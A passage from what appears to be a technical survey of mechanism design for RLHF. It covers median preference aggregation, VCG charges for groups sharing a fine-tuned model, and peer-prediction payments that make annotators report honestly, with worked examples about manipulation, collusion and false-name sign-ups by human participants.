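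The result about exaggeration has the same weakness. If three annotators value a feature at $0.1$, $0.1$ and $-1$, the algorithm leaves the feature at zero when its confidence sets are wide. If the two annotators who favor the feature both exaggerate, the model maximizes it and total welfare falls from 0 to $-0.8$.

### Features that come in bundles

The box assumption is strong. In the two-response setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the polytope of achievable outcomes is a zonotope, a shape made by adding up one line segment per query, each pointing in the direction in which the two responses differ. It is a box along the feature axes only if the responses in every query differ in a single feature, and longer answers usually differ from shorter ones in other ways too. The assumption is more plausible for a model that can write any response, since it could produce long answers in either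 a formal or an informal style. It is still unlikely to hold for features that limit each other, such as brevity and completeness.

Without the box, the median can be manipulated even if the developer knows everyone's tastes exactly. Suppose the model must choose between two responses, and the first is one unit longer and one unit more formal than the second.

| Annotator | Taste for length | Taste for formality | Gain from the first response |
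|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Ben | 0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Carla | −4 | 2 | −2 |
| Median | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The median vector favors the second response, as do Ben and Carla. But if Ana claims to value formality at $+1$, the median for formality rises to $+1$ and the model gives the first response. She could not have changed the result by misreporting in a direct vote between the two responses, so voting on each query does not require a box.

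Adding the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model would also break the honesty guarantee. The algorithm has no such penalty, and honesty is a dominant strategy only because the policy depends on the sign of the median and not its size. Suppose a model with the penalty, at $\lambda=1$, chooses between two responses, and three annotators value the first over the second by $-0.5$, $0.2$ and $0.8$. If all three report honestly, the model chooses the first response with a probability of 55 percent. The middle annotator can raise this to 69 percent by reporting $0.8$ instead of $0.2$.

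The box doesn't protect against groups either. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) notes that taking the median coordinate by coordinate is strategyproof against individuals but not against coalitions. Suppose Ana's tastes are $(3,-1)$, Ben's are $(-1,3)$ and Carla's are $(-1,-1)$. If all three report honestly, a majority rejects each feature, which leaves Ana and Ben with $-2$ each. If Ana and Ben agree to claim that they like both features, each gets $+2$ and Carla drops from $+2$ to $-2$. Total welfare rises because the trade lets Ana's and Ben's strong preferences count.

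The remaining assumptions concern the reward model. If annotators sometimes pick at random, a Bradley-Terry fit underestimates how strong their tastes are. With a single feature, it still gets the direction right, which is enough for the median. With several correlated features, the signs can change too, and confidence sets calculated under the wrong choice model may be too small to account for this. Rewards must also be linear in fixed features. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that such guarantees hold exactly if developers train only a final linear layer on top of a frozen model, and only approximately if training also changes the model's internal representation.

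### Later work

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their bounds to multi-step tasks, such as conversations, under the same box assumption. The March 2025 version of their paper offers mathematical evidence for the algorithm but no experiments.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites their work to support the view that strict strategyproofness is usually too restrictive. It proposes a method for making a policy reflect the sizes of different groups, and measures a group's utility by the probability that the policy gives the group's favorite response. Groups then do best to name their true favorite, but they may still gain by misreporting the rest of their ranking, and the paper proves only a limit on that gain. Hao and Duan raise a different objection, that when developers repeatedly collect labels on questions with a correct answer, the median never gives more weight to the most accurate annotator,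 so its losses keep accumulating.

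## Charging for influence when reward models are inexact

The median rule ignores how strongly people feel, which discourages exaggeration but can also make it pick the wrong model. A provider that can charge people can instead add up everyone's reported rewards, strength included, and make exaggeration expensive. Sun and colleagues work out the charges for their fine-tuning game, in which each group reports a reward model and a size.

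When training is free, groups can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the provider maximizes regularized welfare (the weighted sum of values minus the penalty for leaving the initial model) and charges nothing. A group that gives every response a positive reward, but likes some more than others, can then always gain by understating its reward for its least favorite response, whatever the other groups report. A group whose lowest reward is already zero can usually gain by misreporting as well. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty and rewards scaled to a maximum of 1, the group can gain if it gives some response a reward strictly between 0 and 1 that differs from the average reward it gets from the trained model. Almost any group that compares more than two responses will meet this condition.

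### What each group pays

Let $D(\pi)$ be the penalty and write the provider's objective as

$$S(\pi) = \sum_j w_j v_j(\pi) - D(\pi).$$

Let $S_{-i}$ be the same objective without group $i$'s value but with the penalty still included. The provider trains the model $\pi^*$ that maximizes $S$ for the reported rewards and sizes. It also works out $\pi_{-i}$, the model it would have trained if group $i$ had stayed away. Group $i$ pays

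$$p_i = S_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) - S_{-i}(\pi^*),$$

which is what its presence costs everyone else, by their own reports. This is a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment adapted to an objective with an extra term. Economists call a rule that maximizes a weighted sum of values plus a fixed term an affine maximizer.

The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy takes only a few lines. If group $i$'s report leads to the model $\pi$, its utility is

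$$w_i v_i(\pi) - p_i = \big[w_i v_i(\pi) + S_{-i}(\pi)\big] - S_{-i}(\pi_{-i}).$$

The last term doesn't depend on group $i$'s report. The bracket is the provider's objective, computed with group $i$'s true rewards and size and the other groups' reports. If group $i$ is honest, the provider maximizes exactly this bracket, so no lie can lead to a model that group $i$ prefers after paying. The proof covers lies about both size and rewards, and it doesn't assume that the other groups are honest.

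Suppose there are two groups of one member each, two responses, a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, and a Kullback-Leibler penalty with weight 1. Group 1's true rewards are $(1, 0.5)$ and group 2's are $(0.5, 1)$. Group 2 reports its rewards honestly.

| Group 1's report | Chance of first response | Value to group 1 | Charge | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), honest | 50% | 0.750 | 0.031 | 0.719 |
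| (1, 0) | 62% | 0.811 | 0.122 | 0.689 |

Lying yields a gain of 0.061 without charges and a loss of 0.030 with them. The provider's objective also falls by 0.030. The two groups' values add up to 1.5 in both cases, so the whole loss comes from moving the model away from the reference.

An honest group never loses by joining if it would use the shared model anyway. If group 1 had stayed out, the model would have favored the second response, and group 1 would have received 0.689 and paid nothing.

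Because $S_{-i}$ includes the penalty, each group pays for pulling the model away from the reference. If both groups had rewards of $(1, 0.5)$, each would still pay 0.026, even though each makes the other better off by taking part. Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024) use the same objective in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* to sell advertisers influence over a chatbot's answers, and they count this charge as an advantage. The reference model acts as a rival bidder, so even a single advertiser pays something.

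### Why the provider can't choose other charges

A provider might want to raise the charges to cover its training costs or lower them to attract more groups, but it can't change them much if groups are to report their preferences honestly.

Suppose group 1's rewards are either $(1, 0.5)$ or $(1, 0)$, and group 2 reports honestly. If group 1 reports $(1, 0)$ instead of $(1, 0.5)$, the resulting model is worth 0.061 more to it if its true rewards are $(1, 0.5)$, and 0.122 more if they are $(1, 0)$. The charge for reporting $(1, 0)$ must therefore be higher by at least 0.061, or a group with rewards $(1, 0.5)$ would report $(1, 0)$, and by at most 0.122, or a group with rewards $(1, 0)$ would report $(1, 0.5)$. Allowing rewards in between, such as $(1, 0.45)$ and $(1, 0.4)$, narrows this range, because groups with neighboring rewards must also have no reason to imitate each other. With ten equal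 steps, the width of the range falls from 0.061 to 0.006. As the steps get smaller, the width approaches zero and the difference in charges approaches 0.092, which is the difference under VCG charges.

The leeway vanishes because training is continuous, meaning that a small change in the reports leads to a small change in the model. Sun and colleagues prove this for Kullback-Leibler penalties and for another common penalty, the $\chi^2$ divergence. Group sizes change only in whole numbers, but a group that likes all responses equally has no effect on the model, whatever its size. One can therefore gradually make a group's rewards equal across responses, change its size, and gradually restore the rewards, without a jump in the model.

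Any other charge that makes honesty dominant therefore differs from $p_i$ only by an amount that group $i$'s report can't affect, which economists call payment equivalence. So a 10 percent surcharge on $p_i$ would give some groups a reason to lie. If the provider wants never to pay a group, it can't charge less than $p_i$. If it also wants every honest group to have nonnegative utility, in some cases it can add almost nothing to $p_i$. Sun and colleagues construct a case in which one group wants only a response that the reference model almost never gives and every other group opposes. The trained model is worth next to nothing to that group, so any noticeable extra fee would exceed its value.

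### How much a wrong reward model matters

So far the provider has used exactly the rewards that the groups reported. Suppose instead that it works with an estimate $\widehat{\mathrm{rm}}_i$ that is within $\varepsilon$ of group $i$'s reported reward for every response. Let $\hat S$ be the objective with this estimate in place of group $i$'s true rewards, and let $\hat\pi$ be the model that maximizes it when group $i$ is honest. Since a model's value is an average of rewards, $S$ and $\hat S$ differ by at most $w_i\varepsilon$ for any model. For any model $\pi'$ that group $i$ could obtain by lying,

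$$S(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat S(\hat\pi) - w_i\varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat S(\pi') - w_i\varepsilon \;\ge\; S(\pi') - 2w_i\varepsilon.$$

Group $i$'s utility is $S$ minus a constant, so lying gains it at most $2w_i\varepsilon$. Sun and colleagues prove this bound for random errors that are independent across groups. The bound is just as strong when the estimates for the other groups are badly wrong. A wrong estimate of group 2 affects group $i$ the same way as a different report from group 2 would, and honesty is best for group $i$ whatever group 2 reports.

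In the example, lying gains only 0.061 even when it's free, so the bound is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.03, or 6 percent of the gap between group 1's two rewards. Few reward models are likely to be that accurate on every possible response. Scaling rewards to sum to 1 instead makes the requirement harder to meet. With a thousand responses, the average reward is 0.001, and an error of 0.01 would be ten times that.

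The bound is pessimistic, though. If the provider mistakenly estimates group 1's rewards as $(1, 0.6)$, then $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the bound allows a gain of 0.2, but group 1 can gain at most about 0.001 by misreporting to correct the estimate. The objective is almost flat near its maximum, so a slightly wrong model lowers it very little. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty of weight $\lambda$, we can get a second limit on the gain, $w_i^2\varepsilon^2/(2\lambda)$, by applying Hoeffding's lemma (a standard inequality for bounded random variables) to the closed-form policy. This limit is 0.005 here. It is tighter than $2w_i\varepsilon$ unless $w_i\varepsilon$ exceeds $4\lambda$, as it might for a very large group or a very weak penalty.

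The same flatness means that a group loses little from a small lie. Sun and colleagues simulated five groups and ten responses, and had one group exaggerate how much it liked its favorite response and disliked its least favorite. Doubling a small exaggeration roughly doubled the increase in the group's value and quadrupled its loss of utility after charges. For the smallest exaggeration, 0.001, the average loss was about 0.00001. A group that finds it hard to work out its exact rewards therefore has little financial reason to eliminate very small errors.

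Errors can do more damage to welfare than to incentives, because the errors of all groups add up. If every group's estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, the trained model can fall short of the best value of the objective by up to $2\varepsilon\sum_i w_i$. With 100 groups of equal size, this bound is 100 times the limit on what any one group could gain by lying.

### Learning values from comparisons

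The bound takes $\varepsilon$ as given. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) derives $\varepsilon$ from the number of comparisons each person makes. In its setting, a planner allocates resources, such as cuts in electricity use, among people who bear private costs. The planner asks each person to choose between pairs of allocations, estimates their costs from the choices, and computes VCG payments from the estimates.

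Costs are linear in $d$ known features, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The planner picks the pairs by D-optimal design, a statistical method that here keeps the error of the least certain prediction as small as possible. This removes the coverage problem that arose with the median rule. At most $d(d+1)/2$ different pairs are needed, and the planner repeats them as often as it likes. After $K$ comparisons per person, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a person's gain from lying is at most

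$$\varepsilon_K(\delta) = \tilde{\mathcal O}\!\left(d\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{K}}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The bound shrinks with more comparisons at about the same rate as the one for the median rule. The proof follows the same steps as the $2w_i\varepsilon$ bound, except that it uses errors in the difference between two allocations, which is all that comparisons can reveal. An honest person might also lose up to $\varepsilon_K(\delta)$ by taking part, and the total cost for $N$ people is within $N\varepsilon_K(\delta/N)$ of the minimum.

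The theorem behind these rates requires more than $d(d+1)/2$ comparisons from each person, or more than 120 with 15 features and 5,050 with 100. Its constant also grows quickly with the range of costs, because someone who nearly always makes the same choice reveals little about how much they care. This factor alone makes the bound about six times larger when the largest gap is 5 instead of close to 0.

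Landolt and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated electricity market, not a language model. One simulated consumer answered as if its costs were higher or lower than they were. With 1,000 comparisons, the largest gain from misreporting in any run was 0.03, compared with 0.22 when the planner paid people their estimated costs.

Honesty here again means choosing with Bradley-Terry noise, so someone with group 1's rewards should name the first response 62 percent of the time. Suppose they're careful and name it every time, and the estimator puts the gap at 5, the largest value it allows. With group 2 as before, the first response then comes up 99 percent of the time. Their value rises to 0.995, but the charge is 0.908, so they end up with 0.086 instead of 0.719. Always naming their favorite helped people under pooled training, but with VCG charges it leaves this annotator worse off, because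 the added charge exceeds the added value.

Landolt and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the planner knows how noisy each person's choices are. They also sketch a way to measure the noise by offering the same allocation twice with different payments attached. Someone who often picks the lower payment is a noisy chooser, and the planner rescales their estimated costs accordingly. But a person who finds it hard to compare two essays may have no trouble comparing two sums of money. The planner would then probably overestimate how careful people are with texts, and so underestimate how much they care about them. Landolt and colleagues leave robustness to a wrong choice model as an open problem.

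### Errors that reward models share

More comparisons reduce random error but not systematic error. Suppose the provider's reward models all underrate the second response by 0.2, perhaps because it is short and they were fine-tuned from a model that favors long answers. The estimates are then $(1, 0.3)$ for group 1 and $(0.5, 0.8)$ for group 2, and the trained model gives the first response 60 percent of the time instead of 50. Group 2's utility falls from 0.719 to 0.690. It could recover 0.005 by exaggerating just enough to correct its own estimate, but it can't correct the error in group 1's estimate, which causes most of its loss. Honesty is therefore still close to optimal for group 2, even though the error lowers its utility.

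Shared errors also add up across groups. With 100 groups, a shared error of 0.2 distorts the total gap between two responses by 20, while independent errors with a typical size of 0.2 would distort it by about 2.

Sharing parts between reward models can also weaken the incentive guarantee. The proofs require that group $i$'s report not affect the provider's estimates of anyone else. Landolt and colleagues ensure this by estimating each person's costs only from that person's answers. A developer with few labels per person will often prefer to learn common features from everyone's labels, and then one group's labels can change the estimates of other groups. If group 1 could label in a way that made group 2 look indifferent, the model would favor the first response 62 percent of the time and the charge would be only 0.030. Group 1's utility would rise from 0.719 to 0.781.

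### Lies tested on Llama-2

Sun and colleagues also tested their charges on Llama-2 7B, a small open-weight model Meta released in 2023. In one task, a group that valued harmlessness shared an assistant with a group that valued humor. In the other, the two groups wanted summaries that scored well on quality and on faithfulness to the source. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. Group 1 lied either by overstating its size or by exaggerating how far its rewards differed from the other group's.

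To save computing time, the researchers trained one model on each reward instead of retraining for every report. They then averaged the two models' weights in different proportions and let the provider choose the best mixture. Both kinds of lie could raise group 1's value, but the charges rose as well, and honesty gave the highest utility in every case.

Another simulation used published results for three groups, of sizes 4, 5 and 3, that valued helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. When the first group claimed to be twice its size, its value rose from 1.05 to 3.54, but its utility fell by 2.26, from 0.43 to $-1.83$. Welfare fell by the same amount, from 6.94 to 4.68, as the proof requires.

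In the experiments with real language models, groups can gain by telling simple lies when there are no charges. This is more informative than the result that honesty is the best strategy with charges, which follows from the algebra because the researchers measured each group's utility with the same reward models they used to compute the charges. No people took part, so the experiments are early evidence about the arithmetic and can't show whether annotators would understand the charges or whether the reward models matched anyone's actual preferences.

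### Training without each group

To compute $p_i$, the provider has to know $\pi_{-i}$, the model it would have trained without group $i$. With twenty groups, that means twenty extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts, both of which replace $\pi_{-i}$ with a substitute that takes less compute.

The first shortcut uses the checkpoints that developers normally save while training the final model, and picks the one that is best for the other groups. It needs no extra training, and no charge is negative because the final model is one of the candidates. But group $i$'s report influences the checkpoints and therefore its own charge, so reporting honestly is no longer guaranteed to be its best strategy. Sun and colleagues argue that this dependence is too complicated to exploit in practice, which is plausible but unproven.

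The second shortcut trains a model without group $i$ but stops early. Group $i$ has no influence on that run, so honesty remains a dominant strategy. However, the unfinished model may serve the other groups worse than the final model does. The charge is then negative, and the provider pays the group. Since neither substitute is better than $\pi_{-i}$, the provider never collects more than the full charge and will often collect less.

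The final training run is inexact too. The proof assumes that the provider finds the model that maximizes $S$. If the provider stops at a worse model, a lie might steer it to a better one, which is why Soumalias and colleagues reject ordinary VCG payments. When an honest report leads to a model within $\eta$ of the maximum, no one can gain more than $\eta$ by lying, but $\eta$ is hard to measure for a large language model.

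Their own mechanism, MOSAIC, avoids the problem by optimizing exactly over a limited set of replies. For each user query, a language model writes $M$ candidate replies. Every advertiser scores them, and the platform draws one at random, with higher odds for replies with a high total score and a high probability under the reference model. These odds exactly maximize regularized welfare over the $M$ candidates. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy even if the candidates are a poor sample of all possible replies, and as $M$ grows the replies approach those of the ideal fine-tuned model. In tests with two advertisers, twenty candidates were enough to come close to that ideal when the model writing them had a short description of each advertiser. The proof takes the candidates as given, so it doesn't cover an advertiser who words that description to influence them.

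### Allies and false names

VCG charges are vulnerable to collusion between groups. Suppose groups A and B each have one member and rewards of $(1, 0.5)$ for two responses, and group C has two members with rewards of $(0.5, 1)$. If all three report honestly, the two responses are equally likely, and A and B each get a utility of 0.719 after charges. If A and B both report $(1, 0)$, the first response comes up 73 percent of the time. Each then pays 0.111 instead of 0.031 but ends up with 0.755, while C's utility falls from 1.38 to 1.19. B's false report lowers the charge for A's lie by making the first response look better for the other groups, and A's report does the same for B. They don't need to pay each other or sign a contract.

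A single group can get the same effect by signing up under several names. In the original example, with group 2 honest and figures rounded to three decimals, group 1's options are:

| How group 1 enters | Value | Total charge | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, honestly | 0.750 | 0.031 | 0.719 |
| Once, claiming two members | 0.811 | 0.122 | 0.689 |
| Under two names, with honest rewards | 0.811 | 0.061 | 0.751 |
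| Under ten names, with honest rewards | 0.995 | 0.016 | 0.978 |

A group gets the same model whether it claims two members or uses two names, but using two names halves its charge. This is because the provider, when computing the charge for one name, counts the other as a separate group that benefits. If the group uses ten names, each makes so little difference that the charge for it is almost zero, yet the group still controls the model.

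Sun and colleagues' guarantee therefore covers lies about size only if the provider can verify participants' identities. The provider can probably do this for the departments of a company or the hospitals in a city. Anonymous crowd workers are much harder to verify because they can open new accounts in minutes.

### People who can't be charged

Charging the groups in Sun and colleagues' setting is natural because they are customers, but annotators usually expect to be paid. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, also propose VCG-style charges for annotators, and suggest that a government might impose them as taxes or a company might use negative payments.

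Park and colleagues have annotators report a probability for each answer instead of picking one. One of their examples shows why charges are needed. It pools opinions by taking the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescaling. If one annotator's opinion is 60 to 40 in favor of the first answer and everyone else's is 20 to 80, the pooled opinion is 33 to 67. The lone annotator can move it to exactly 60 to 40 by claiming about 87 to 13. Park and colleagues assume that annotators want the pooled opinion to be close to their own. They choose the pooled opinion with the smallest total distance to the reported opinions, and charge each annotator for the distance their report adds for the others.

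That assumption leaves out the training step. Park and colleagues feed the pooled opinion into direct preference optimization. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and equal odds in the reference model, a pooled opinion of 60 to 40 trains the model to give the first answer 98 percent of the time. An annotator who cares about the model's behavior rather than the pooled opinion would face the wrong charges.

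All of these rules also measure preferences in money. If two annotators care equally about an answer, the poorer one will be willing to pay less for it and so will have less influence. People who use the model without taking part have no say. In the advertising auction, the user who asked the question doesn't bid, and only the penalty for departing from the reference model protects their interests. Where charges are impossible or unfair, the provider has to use rules without payments, such as voting on each query or taking medians.

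A milder version would pay each annotator a fixed fee and deduct the charge from it. Honesty would remain a dominant strategy, because the fee doesn't depend on the report. But the fee has to be large enough to cover the charge, and anyone who signs up under additional names collects a fee as well as influence for each one. The fee also attracts people who don't care what the model does. VCG charges give them no reason to lie, but also no reason to read the responses. Paying for careful work requires a different kind of payment.

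## Paying annotators by comparing their answers

Many people who label responses don't care how the trained model behaves. They care about their pay, or about a rating that brings them more work, and careful reading takes time. The developer usually can't pay them for matching the correct labels, because it hired them to find those labels. It can only compare one annotator's answers with another's. Economists call payment rules based on such comparisons peer prediction. Rawat argues that annotators' incentives matter in RLHF because they determine which preferences the developer observes.

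### Why agreement is the wrong thing to reward

Suppose annotators label responses as harmless or harmful, and 90 percent of the responses are harmless. Each annotator judges correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. An annotator then judges 26 percent of responses to be harmful, and most of these are actually harmless.

The developer pays Ana 1 whenever her label matches Ben's. Ana reads a response and finds it harmful. Because harmful responses are rare, there is only a 31 percent chance that she is right and a 38.5 percent chance that Ben also says "harmful". Her expected payment is 0.385 if she says "harmful" and 0.615 if she says "harmless", so she says "harmless". If Ben reasons the same way, neither of them ever flags a response. Paying Ana a fixed amount for each correct label instead would not help, since "harmless" would still have a 69 percent chance of being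 correct.

When annotators compare two responses, the developer can shuffle their order, so that "first" and "second" are equally common answers. But annotators can still see, for example, which response is longer. If the longer one is better nine times in ten, someone who finds the shorter one better has the same reason not to say so.

One remedy is to divide the reward by how often annotators give each label, so that agreeing on a rare label pays more. "Harmful" makes up 26 percent of honest labels and "harmless" 74 percent.

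| What Ana finds | Expected pay if honest | Expected pay if she lies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.385 / 0.26 = 1.48 | 0.615 / 0.74 = 0.83 |
| Harmless | 0.784 / 0.74 = 1.06 | 0.216 / 0.26 = 0.83 |

Ana now expects to earn more by answering honestly, because her own judgment makes her think Ben is more likely than usual to judge the same way. When she finds a response harmful, her estimate of the chance that Ben will call it harmful rises from 26 to 38.5 percent, though "harmless" remains his likelier answer.

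The developer has to estimate the share of "harmful" labels, which is 26 percent here. If it uses $q$ instead, an annotator who finds a response harmful is honest when $0.385/q > 0.615/(1-q)$, which means $q < 0.385$. One who finds it harmless is honest when $0.784/(1-q) > 0.216/q$, which means $q > 0.216$. The estimate can therefore be 12 percentage points too high but only 4 too low. The developer could easily fall below this range by using the share of responses that really are harmful, which is 10 percent. Annotators who find a response harmless would then expect a payment of 0.87 for saying so and 2.16 for calling it harmful.

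No fixed rule that pays for a single pair of labels can avoid this dependence. In a project where 64 percent of responses are harmful, Ana would expect Ben to say "harmful" with probability 0.385 after she found a response *harmless*. Her expected pay for each label would be the same as in the original project, so a rule that strictly rewards honesty in one project must reward lying in the other.

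### What the developer and the annotators must know

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the general method in 2005. Ana reports only her label. The developer calculates the probability she should assign, given that label, to Ben saying "harmful", and scores this forecast against his actual label with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which an honest forecast has the highest expected score. A quadratic rule, for example, pays 1 minus the squared error. The forecast is 0.385 if Ana reports "harmful" and 0.216 if she reports "harmless". Lying moves the forecast by 0.168 and lowers her expected score by the square of that, 0.028.

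The developer needs to know how common each kind of response is and how accurate the annotators are, and the annotators must hold the same beliefs. A developer who thinks the two kinds are equally common would use forecasts of 0.68 and 0.32. Ana's belief of 0.385 is closer to 0.32, so she would again hide what she found. The developer would also have to pay about $14 per point to make 10 cents' worth of effort worthwhile, because reading each response raises the expected score by only 0.0074 compared with always saying "harmless".

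With Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), the developer does not need to know any of these probabilities. Each annotator gives a label and predicts what share of the others will give each label. The score for choosing label $k$ is $\ln(\bar x_k/\bar y_k)$, where $\bar x_k$ is the share of annotators who chose it and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of the predicted shares. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. When a response is harmful, 80 percent of a large honest group label it "harmful", although the group's average prediction for that label is only 34 percent. An annotator who finds a response harmful therefore expects a score of 0.13 for answering "harmful" and $-0.31$ for answering "harmless".

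The annotators still need a common prior, meaning they all hold the same beliefs before reading, and any two who reach the same judgment must make the same predictions. The group must also be large enough that one person barely affects the shares, but many projects collect only a few labels per response.

Multi-task methods use many items to replace the missing knowledge. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed one in 2013, and Victor Shnayder and colleagues extended the approach in 2016. Ana's score is her rate of agreement with Ben on the same response, minus the rate at which her label on one response matches his label on a different one. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, derive its expected value for two labels. If both people label everything, it is

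$$2\pi(1-\pi)\,\eta_i\,\eta_j,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of harmful responses and $\eta_i$ is how much more often annotator $i$ says "harmful" when a response is harmful than when it is harmless. For honest annotators $\eta$ is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, and the expected score is 0.065. It is zero for someone who ignores the responses, however they choose their labels, and negative for someone who reverses them.

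Neither side needs to know the probabilities here. Ana only needs to believe that Ben's labels tend to be informative. Instead of a prior, the method assumes that the items are alike and that each annotator treats them all the same way. With more than two labels, Shnayder and colleagues' rule also requires knowing which labels tend to occur together. The method also needs a lot of data. In this example, Ana and Ben must share about 300 responses before her average score is reliably above zero.

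Yuqing Kong's method gives a stronger guarantee, making honesty a dominant strategy with a finite number of items. For two labels, the developer counts how often each combination of Ana's and Ben's labels occurs and takes the determinant of the resulting two-by-two table. The developer does this for two separate batches of items and pays the product of the two determinants. If Ana garbles her labels, the determinant shrinks in both batches, whatever strategy Ben uses. If Ben's labels are uninformative, Ana's expected payment is zero whatever she does, so she has no incentive to lie but also none to read the items.

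### Agreeing without reading

Except for Kong's, all of these methods guarantee only that honesty is Ana's best choice if the others are honest. Other patterns of behavior can also be stable, and some pay better. When the developer divides the reward by label frequency, honest annotators earn 1.17 per response on average. If they all label everything "harmful" without reading, each earns $1/0.26 = 3.85$ per response, and nobody gains by being the only one to stop. Miller and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. With the quadratic rule, annotators who all say "harmless" score 0.95, compared with 0.81 for honest ones.

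The multi-task score removes the incentive to give every response the same label. Annotators who do this always agree on the same response, but they also always agree across different responses, so they score zero. Jiang and colleagues call a rule "informed truthful", the standard term, if honesty pays at least as much as any other reporting pattern and strictly more than any pattern that ignores the evidence. Under a "strongly truthful" rule, honesty pays strictly more than every alternative.

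Relabelling is harder to rule out. If all the annotators swap the labels "harmless" and "harmful", their multi-task scores and their payments under Kong's method stay the same. Kong and Grant Schoenebeck showed in 2019 that no method without a prior can prevent this. Annotators are unlikely to all swap labels that have an ordinary meaning, and a few responses with known labels would reveal it if they did.

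I think a more practical danger is that annotators will coordinate on an easily seen feature, such as length. Suppose they compare pairs of responses in random order, either response is equally likely to be better, and careful judgments are 80 percent accurate. Honest annotators then agree 68 percent of the time on the same pair and 50 percent across different pairs, so their score, the difference between the two rates, is 0.18. If they all choose the longer response, they always agree on the same pair and score 0.50. The usual theorems don't cover this case because they assume that annotators' errors are independent once the truth is fixed, and the errors aren't independent when everyone can rely on length.

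The usual guarantees can also fail when scores determine bonuses or ratings. They concern expected scores, so they only hold for people whose utility is linear in the score, as Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. Suppose annotators are scored by the frequency rule and get a bonus for scoring above 2 on a response. Ana finds the response harmless. If she says so, she scores at most 1.35 and can't get the bonus, but if she reports "harmful", she gets it with probability 0.216. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for rules under which honesty gives the best chance of passing any given threshold, and construct one for two possible judgments.

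Jiang and colleagues face the same issue because their system rewards web pages with a place in an AI-written summary instead of money. It scores each page by how informatively it agrees with other pages, and includes the page only if its score exceeds a threshold. The system tests each page only on claims taken from the other pages, so the page's author can't choose the questions. With enough claims, an honest page's score is very likely to be close to its average, which makes a threshold safer to use. The other pages must also be informative on average, because an honest page among mostly misleading ones would score badly.

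### Adding a safety margin

Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, return to methods that use a prior, and ask how to choose payments when the prior may be wrong. Let $X_i$ be what Ana observes, $X_j$ what Ben observes, $c$ her cost of reading, and $R(z,y)$ her payment when she reports $z$ and Ben reports $y$. For an estimated joint distribution $p$ of the observations, the developer solves

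$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{R}\quad & \kappa \\
\text{subject to}\quad & |R(z,y)| \le \kappa \quad \text{for all } z, y,\\
& \mathbb{E}_p[R(X_i,X_j)\mid X_i] \ge c+\delta,\\
& \mathbb{E}_p[R(z,X_j)\mid X_i] \le c-\delta \quad \text{for } z\neq X_i,\\
& \mathbb{E}_p[R(z,X_j)] \le -\delta \quad \text{for every } z.
\end{aligned}
$$

The conditions below the limit on $R$ ensure that honest work covers its cost, that lying after reading doesn't, and that guessing without reading loses money. This is a linear program, so a computer can solve it quickly. If there is no margin ($\delta=0$) and the objective is expected payment, the developer can pay exactly $c$ on average, as long as each observation leads to a sufficiently distinct belief about Ben. Like Crémer and McLean's bets, such payments leave people no surplus, and a slight error in $p$ can make the payments violate the conditions.

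With a margin, the same payments still work under the true distribution $p^*$ if

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p(\cdot\mid x),\,p^*(\cdot\mid x)\big) \le \frac{\delta}{2\kappa}$$

for each observation $x$, and also for the belief of someone who hasn't read the item. Total variation, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. An error of $\eta$ changes an expected payment by at most $2\eta\kappa$, so the margin absorbs it. This is why the program minimizes the largest payment and not the average one.

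Han and colleagues' running example has equal numbers of cat and tiger pictures, annotators who are 90 percent accurate, and a cost of 0.1. Solving the program for $\delta = 0.1$ adds a middle case to the two payment rules they compare:

| Rule | Agree | Disagree | Average pay | Lowest accuracy at which honest work pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.156 | −0.156 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Margin of 0.1 | 0.369 | −0.569 | 0.20 | 83% |
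| Flat payments of 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.64 | 66% |

The flat payments tolerate the largest error in the assumed accuracy, but they cost the most and protect less well against a wrong estimate of how common cats are. If 60 percent of the pictures show cats, someone who always says "cat" without looking earns 0.16 per picture under the flat rule but loses 0.025 under the rule with the margin.

Han and colleagues also bound the cost of tolerating errors up to $\eta$. Let $d$ be the number of labels, $\gamma$ the frequency of the most common observation, and $b$ a number that grows as Ana's observation tells her less about Ben's. The developer then pays each annotator at most

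$$c + \frac{4b(\gamma d+1)\,\eta}{(1-\gamma) - 2b\big((1+\gamma)d+2\big)\eta}\;c$$

on average. For small errors the extra cost grows in proportion to $\eta$. It becomes infinite at a certain threshold, beyond which the construction no longer works.

The threshold depends heavily on how balanced the labels are. In the example with cats and tigers, solving the program directly shows that a large enough margin can guard against errors of up to 12 percentage points. In the example with harmful responses, the guarantee covers errors of at most about 1.4 points, however much the developer pays. Finding a response harmless raises the chance that Ben calls it harmless from 74 to only 78 percent, so a small error makes someone who has read the response look like someone who hasn't. Margins work best when observations lead to clearly different beliefs, which is also when Lopomo and colleagues found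 that bets could survive small errors.

### Learning beliefs while paying for labels

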